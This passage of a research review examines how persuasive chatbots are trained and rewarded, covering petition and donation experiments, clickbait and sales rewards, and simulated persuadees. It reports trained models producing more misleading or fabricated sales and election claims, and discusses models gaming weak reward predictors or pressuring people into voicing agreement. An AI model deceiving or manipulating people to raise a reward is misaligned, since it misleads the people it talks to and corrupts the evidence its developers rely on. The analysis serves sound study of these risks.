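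The donation experiment recorded both ratings and gifts, so much of the necessary data already exists. But Hackenburg and colleagues have released only 24 example transcripts. They keep the rest private under a UK AI Security Institute policy, because transcripts often contain personal data and, if labelled with outcomes, could be used to train persuasive models.

### Agreeing with a petition and signing it

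Measuring opinion change avoids the problems with ratings, but persuaders often want action as well. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues measured both in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. They instructed the models to get people to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, animal welfare and child poverty, without revealing that aim. Participants rated their support for the petition on a seven-point scale before and after a chat of about seven minutes. To count as signing, they had to open the petition's website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and submit the form. A control group chatted about a neutral subject such as recycling.

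In the first experiment, people who had discussed the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than the control group. They also gave the organisation behind it 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. They were 11.3 points more likely to leave money raised during the study with that organisation instead of moving it to another charity. They put slightly more effort into a tedious clicking task that earned money for the cause, but that effect depended largely on a single petition. In the second experiment, discussing the petition raised signing by 19.7 points.

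The researchers then asked whether the conditions that changed opinions most also won the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 conditions, with five models each given three kinds of instructions. The second had eight, one for each persuasion strategy. The table gives the correlations across conditions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Compared across conditions | First experiment | Second experiment |
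|---|---|---|
| Effect on support for the petition and effect on signing | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| How much people said they had learned and effect on support | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| How much people said they had learned and effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |

The first row is weak evidence of no relationship, because the two experiments had only 15 and eight conditions. The correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. Noise also makes correlations look weaker than they are. Each of the 15 conditions had only about 430 people, so chance alone could shift its signing rate by around two points. In the second experiment, judging by the researchers' test for differences between strategies, roughly a third of the variation in signing was noise. That much noise would make even a perfect correlation look like one of about 0.8, so the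 second experiment only just excludes a perfect correlation and doesn't exclude a moderate one.

Comparing instructions directly gives better evidence, because it pools thousands of conversations. In the first experiment, telling the model to present facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions. But the two raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the fact-heavy strategy was again among the best at changing opinions but the worst of the eight at winning signatures, adding 16.2 points compared with about 20 for the others. The best single strategies for winning signatures were helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2 points) and leading them through increasingly specific commitments (20.6 points). A model allowed to combine every strategy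 did best, at 23.7 points.

Rewarding opinion change would therefore push a model towards the facts that won the fewest signatures. The second row of the table suggests that rewarding people's answers to "did you learn something?" would do the same, because those answers tracked opinion change closely. The general judgements of persuasiveness in O'Keefe's review did not, so how useful a rating is depends on the question people answer.

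The strategies also differed much less in their effects on signing than on support, where effects ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) reports something similar for donations. Language models labelled the strategies in all 1,017 conversations from the $2 charity task, and the labels only weakly predicted giving, although guilt appeals were associated with smaller donations. If the choice of strategy matters little for actions, a reward based on actions gives a model less to learn from each conversation, and any gains would have to come from details that labels like "emotional appeal" don't capture.

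### Different people respond

The chats changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, but won signatures mostly among those who had. The researchers found that this wasn't only because supporters had little room to move up the scale. They compare it to the difference in politics between persuading the unconvinced and mobilising supporters. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that facts might change minds without winning signatures because people who already agree don't need more reasons.

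Older research suggests the opposite. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour in 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. The version that did better on one outcome generally did better on the others by a similar amount, and effects on intentions were an especially good guide to effects on behaviour. This is much more evidence than two petition experiments. But an average over many kinds of message can hide exceptions, and Hackenburg and colleagues chose several of their strategies because they target action. Commercial and political trainers may also reach more existing supporters than a typical persuasion study does.

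If O'Keefe is right about intentions, people's answers about whether they plan to sign or buy could be a useful reward. They are easier to collect than the actions themselves and closer to those actions than opinions are. But training on them could produce messages that raise stated intentions without raising action, and none of the 317 studies optimized messages for stated intentions.

### AI against professional canvassers

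Hackenburg and colleagues used the petition results when they designed their contest between AI and 18 professional canvassers to raise donations for Save the Children. In a separate experiment on policy opinions, they told the AI to provide as much information as possible, the best strategy for changing opinions. It moved people 5.9 points further than 19 canvassers from the same industry, who moved them 6.9 points compared with the control group. For donations, the researchers switched to what they call "impact-efficacy" information, which means concrete facts about what an individual gift achieves rather than facts about the issue.

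The AI used this strategy to raise donations by 21.3 pence per £1 bonus, against 6.6 pence for the canvassers. It persuaded 6 percentage points more people to give something, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more on average. The AI's effect was about three times the canvassers' on donations, but less than twice theirs on opinions.

The experiment doesn't establish that changing the strategy made the difference, because no group received the opinion-changing instructions and then a chance to donate. Impact-efficacy information ranked fourth or lower among the eight strategies at winning signatures, so another strategy might have raised more. An AI beating canvassers on both measures also doesn't show that the measures reward the same replies, because a capable model can be good at both tasks while using different techniques for each, as the researchers instructed this one to do.

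### How each outcome can rise without a changed belief

Training reinforces whatever raises the measured outcome, and a model can raise each of these measures in at least one way without changing what anyone believes.

Clicks most clearly reward a different skill, arousing curiosity, because a reader clicks a headline before reading the article. People will even click on things they say they dislike. In a Facebook study cited in *Diving Deep into Clickbaits* (2017), 80 per cent of users preferred headlines that helped them decide before clicking whether to read the full article. A trainer could instead reward what happens after the click, but the headline has less influence on that. When Jung and An trained their model to predict from a video's text how long people would watch, it was right 56.2 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

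In *Clickbait?* (2019), Xu, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write sensational headlines. The reward came from a second model, trained to distinguish headlines that drew many comments from plain machine-written summaries. Training on this reward alone produced unnatural phrases, so they balanced it with training to imitate real headlines. Human judges rated 60.8 per cent of the resulting headlines sensational, but neither the reward nor the judges measured whether readers believed what they read.

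Purchases are stronger evidence of belief, since the buyer spends money. But an exaggerated claim can sell a product that the customer later returns. If an honest ad brings 100 sales and 10 returns, and an exaggerated one brings 115 sales and 30 returns, a reward for sales favours the exaggerated ad even though it leaves the shop with 85 lasting sales instead of 90. Counting only the purchases that customers keep, which Alibaba's researchers tried to predict, removes this incentive. It would still reward a discount or a countdown clock that hurries people into buying something they already wanted.

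A message can raise signatures and donations by getting existing supporters to act, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a charity writes to 500 people who support its cause and 500 who don't. One message changes the minds of 50 opponents, 20 of whom sign. Another changes nobody's mind but gets 100 supporters to sign. A reward for signatures scores the second message five times as high, while a reward for opinion change favours the first. The charity may be happy with the second message, because it wanted signatures. The signature count would mislead only someone who took it as evidence of persuasion, or who trained a model on it hoping to win over opponents.

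People may report a changed opinion because they think the researcher wants to hear it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that people's ratings of a message's effectiveness may overstate its persuasive effect for the same reason. A control group that chatted about recycling doesn't remove this bias, because its members heard no argument that they might agree with out of politeness.

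Some of the AI's effect on opinions lasted for months, and that part is very unlikely to be people claiming to agree out of politeness. But most of the effect had faded by then, and those people may have forgotten the arguments, only agreed out of politeness, or both. Politeness is somewhat less likely to explain donations and signatures, because people give up money or an email address, though the donors were only giving away a bonus from the researchers.

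None of the models in these experiments had been trained on the survey answers that their conversations produced. Such training could teach a model to make disagreement awkward, for example by asking people to say they agree just before the chat ends. This would raise its score just as better arguments would. A developer could check for this by giving people something real to sign or donate to, then comparing how often those who had talked with the trained model and those who had talked with the original acted on their new opinions.

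## Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

To save money, many researchers train their chatbots in conversations with other language models instead of real people. A simulated persuadee is a language model instructed to play a customer, donor or voter, often with an invented biography. It answers in seconds, and a whole conversation with a small model typically costs less than a penny, compared with £3 or £4 in pay for a real participant.

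A trainer can also reset a simulated person and try a hundred different replies from the same point in a conversation to see which ones lead to a sale. Simulated people therefore easily meet four of the six requirements for a good reward: they are fast, cheap, low in noise and repeatable on the same case. The other two are in doubt, because a high score may not mean that real people would be persuaded, and a model may be able to raise its score by exploiting the simulated listener. Running more simulated conversations only gives a more precise estimate of how the simulation responds.

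### Moving a model's opinion

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You reward a persuader for shifting the stance of a language-model listener. They base the training on Bayesian persuasion, a theory the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow published in 2011. In it, a sender decides what information to reveal, and a rational listener who knows how the sender decides updates their beliefs accordingly.

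Suppose a product suits 30 of every 100 customers, and customers buy only if they think there is at least a 50 per cent chance that it suits them. A shop that tells them nothing sells to nobody, and one that tells each customer the truth sells to 30. A third shop announces that it will recommend the product to all 30 customers it suits and to 30 of the 70 it doesn't. A recommendation is then right half the time, so all 60 customers who receive one are willing to buy. The customers are not deceived, because their beliefs still average out correctly:

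60% × 50% + 40% × 0% = 30%

The shop doubles its sales by deciding how much to reveal.

Cheng and You took claims from four collections of human arguments, including Reddit's ChangeMyView. The persuader, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, argues for a claim, and a larger Llama model acts as the listener and rates its own stance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The reward is the listener's new score minus its original one, whether or not the claim is true. They trained the persuader on about 2,700 examples, then tested it on three listeners, two of which were not used in training.

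| Listener | Average shift before training | Average shift after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The figures are for conversations with three rounds of persuasion. The persuader improved with all three listeners, so it hadn't just learned the quirks of one model. But the choice of listener affected the results far more than training did. Even before training, the persuader moved Mistral six times as far as Llama. A human audience can't resemble both, and the experiment doesn't show which model is closer to people.

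Cheng and You asked 45 people to read 149 of the conversations and judge the listener's reactions, which the readers found broadly reasonable. This tested whether the listener was believable, but the researchers didn't measure whether the arguments would have changed the readers' own minds. They cite a 2024 study by Durmus and colleagues in which the scores models gave for persuasiveness matched human judgements poorly.

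### Donors who seldom refuse

Donations allow a more direct comparison, because simulated and real people have done nearly the same task. Hong and colleagues took their human training conversations from Wang, Shi and colleagues' *Persuasion for Good* (2019), in which 54 per cent of the people asked to donate gave something.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, ran the task with two AI fundraisers and a third model, GPT-6-Luna, playing donors with 200 different personalities. They tested whether a chatbot does better when it treats each message it sends as the use of a software tool. It did, but whichever method the fundraiser used, between 85 and 97 per cent of simulated donors gave something, and the average gift was between $0.63 and $0.76 out of $2, compared with $0.35 in the human data.

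The comparison between simulated and real donors isn't quite fair, because the original fundraisers were ordinary people and an AI may be better at the job. Hong and colleagues' chatbots raised $0.51 and $0.57 from real people, not far below the simulated averages. But better fundraising is unlikely to explain why almost none of the simulated donors refused. In the experiment with professional canvassers, the share of people who gave was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Almost half of the real people in the original data refused, and a chatbot trained on these simulated donors would get little practice with anyone like them.

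Real people also break promises. Wang and Shi's team studied 236 people who had agreed during the conversation to donate. When these people later entered the amount privately, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. The simulated conversations end as soon as the donor names a valid amount, so the simulated donor has no chance to back out.

Ending the conversation at the first offer can also affect what a chatbot learns. When an AI fundraiser mentioned an amount below $1 in its opening message, perhaps as a small first step, the simulated donor often settled on a small gift and the conversation ended. A chatbot trained in this setup would learn never to open with a small amount. That might work in real fundraising too, or it might only work when conversations stop at the first offer.

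Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, tried to deal with broken promises directly. They work at KDDI Research, the laboratory of a Japanese telecoms company. At each turn their system chooses one of 27 strategies, such as an appeal to the charity's credibility, and usually sends a matching sentence from the original human fundraisers. It learned from 1,000 simulated conversations, with the small open model Mistral 7B as the donor, and its reward was

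0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

The last term penalises the system when a donor agrees to give and then backs out. Three small predictors estimate donations, agreement and changes of mind from the conversation. The donation predictor did best, explaining 15.5 per cent of the variation. The change-of-mind predictor explained 6.3 per cent, and the agreement predictor only 1.5 per cent.

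With the penalty, fewer simulated donors backed out and the system raised slightly more. But Zeng and colleagues tested each version on 240 simulated conversations and scored them with the same weak predictors, so they can't tell whether the system got better at fundraising or at exploiting the predictors. The simulated donor could also lose track of its role. In their sample conversation, the fundraiser asks how much the donor will give, and the donor asks in return whether $2 would feel comfortable for the fundraiser. The system recorded this as an offer.

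Simulated people can also be too favourable to a product. In *Leveraging Language Models and Bandit Algorithms to Drive Adoption of Battery-Electric Vehicles*, Namikoshi, Shamma and colleagues (2024) trained a bandit algorithm at the Toyota Research Institute to choose arguments for electric cars, using simulated Americans. In a repeat of an earlier survey, the simulated participants preferred electric cars more strongly than the real respondents had. The bandit also learned little from them, since its arguments moved preferences by 3.4 points out of 100 and arguments chosen at random moved them by 3.6.

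### Selling to a simulated crowd

The most direct evidence on whether such training carries over to people comes from *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played twenty readers with different biographies, who each commented on both versions and chose one. The model then learned to imitate the version that most readers preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the readers' comments, which might help it learn what part of a pitch had worked.

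El and Zou then tested each trained model against its untrained original on 1,024 new cases per task and had GPT-4o check for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Share of simulated choices won | False or misleading, before | False or misleading, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
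| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The increases varied widely. Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49, more than chance would explain. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which is within the variation between repeated runs of the checker. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that produced that sales gain raised deception by 5.7 per cent.

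One of the trained models described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product description gave no material. A simulated shopper cannot discover that the model made this up, but a real one might check the material or return the case when it arrives. El and Zou suggest that training on real users might therefore produce less fabrication.

They also tested one trained model on people, showing them pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from Llama after text feedback, and asking which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent, plausible range 53 to 59). The simulated shoppers had chosen it 55.9 per cent of the time.

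This close match shows that training against a simulation can improve text in a way real people notice. But the participants gave ratings rather than buying anything, and ratings of this kind often fail to predict which message persuades. The result therefore shows only that simulated ratings can stand in for human ones, and it covers one model on one task.

How El and Zou described the readers also affected what the models learned. In a second set of experiments, they replaced the biographies with a few facts such as age, income and education. The trained models won at least as many choices on average, but the harms changed. Training Qwen to imitate its posts that readers preferred raised disinformation by 139 per cent with biographies, but lowered it by 12 per cent with demographic facts.

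El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election statements through OpenAI's service, but the service rejected the data. They found no similar block for sales or social media. Downloadable models have no such check.

### How well models predict experiments

Most of these worries would shrink if language models could predict how people react to messages. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to play representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments with 469 measured effects. They predicted each effect by comparing the answers of simulated people who saw different messages. The predictions correlated strongly with the real results and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. The correlation was 0.85 in an earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science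 Experiments Using Large Language Models*. It stayed high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't simply remembering results.

Results were similar for field experiments, which measure behaviour outside surveys. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78 per cent accuracy, though the models were less accurate on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

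GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of effects. Training can still work with inflated estimates if they rank messages correctly, but ranking similar messages is harder, and a high correlation across many experiments is little evidence that a simulation can do it. Suppose a simulation's predictions are typically off by three points. If the true effects in a varied collection of experiments differ by about five points, the predictions will correlate with them at 0.86. But if the true effects of different versions of one message differ by about one point, the same simulation will pick the better of two versions only about 60 per cent of the time. It would do better if it made the same mistake about both versions, because the mistakes would cancel.

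Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested simulated people against 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many interventions on the same outcome, as a trainer needs to do. The correlations were lower, about the same as for pooled expert forecasts, and experts have a poor record at picking winning messages. In Jung and An's headline tests, Claude Opus 5.5 did far better than a small untrained model, so larger models may simulate listeners much better than the small ones used in most of these training experiments.

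Predicting who will respond is even harder. *The AI interviewer* describes how Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects, the average differences between conditions, but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where an effect depends on something else, such as the kind of person. A chatbot that learns to adapt its arguments to each listener depends on those interactions.

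A simulation can also look realistic and still be wrong about persuasion. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point in its title. Researchers could adjust simulated donors until 54 per cent of them gave, with the same range of gifts as real people, but the simulated donors might still respond to guilt when real people respond to facts.

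### A reward model in another form

A simulated persuadee does the same job as a reward model but also writes a reply, and training can exploit the mistakes of either. The important difference is what their predictions are based on. The reward model in the *Levers* study had learned from real changes of opinion, while El and Zou's simulated readers were a general-purpose model with a biography in its instructions. A simulation's accuracy depends on the human outcomes used to calibrate it, and most simulated persuadees so far have had no such calibration.

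Calibrating simulated people on real responses makes them more accurate. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. In studies the models hadn't seen, the best one's predictions aligned 36 per cent better with people's real answers. The training data were survey answers, but a charity or shop could train a model on its own donations or sales in the same way.

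Developers can also combine the two kinds of data. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider replacing participants with simulations unreliable, and study how to divide a budget between real people and model predictions. The basic correction is

estimated result = average simulated result + average of (real − simulated) among the people checked

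The second term removes the simulation's bias, so the estimate is right on average even if the simulation is poor. A good simulation makes the estimate more precise. With the best weighting and unlimited simulated data, the number of real people needed falls by the share of individual variation that the simulation explains. If a simulation predicted gifts as well as KDDI's donation predictor, a test that needed 1,000 people would need about 845.

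Simulation saves more when it is used to choose which messages to test on people. With ads as varied as those in the Swayable archive, the best of ten is typically about 1.8 times as effective as the average, and the best of 100 about 2.3 times. If a campaign simulates 100 ads with a model that picks the better of two 60 per cent of the time, and tests only the ten highest scorers on people, its winner will be about twice as effective as the average. Even this weak simulation provides nearly half the gain from testing all 100 ads on people instead of ten, with no extra respondents.

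To train a chatbot on simulated people, a developer could first fine-tune them on a few thousand real conversations until they refuse, hesitate and give as often as real people do. After the chatbot had practised on them, the developer would randomly assign real people to the old and new versions and compare the real gain with the simulated one. If gifts from a £1 bonus have a standard deviation of about 40 pence, detecting a gain of 5 pence takes about 1,000 conversations with each version, or £6,000 to £8,000 in pay. If the gain appeared only with simulated people, the chatbot would have learned to exploit the simulation, and the developer could return to the earlier version.

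Either way, the new conversations would be used to update the simulation so that it reflects how real people respond to the chatbot's newest tactics. Refusals are especially important to include because simulated donors rarely refuse.
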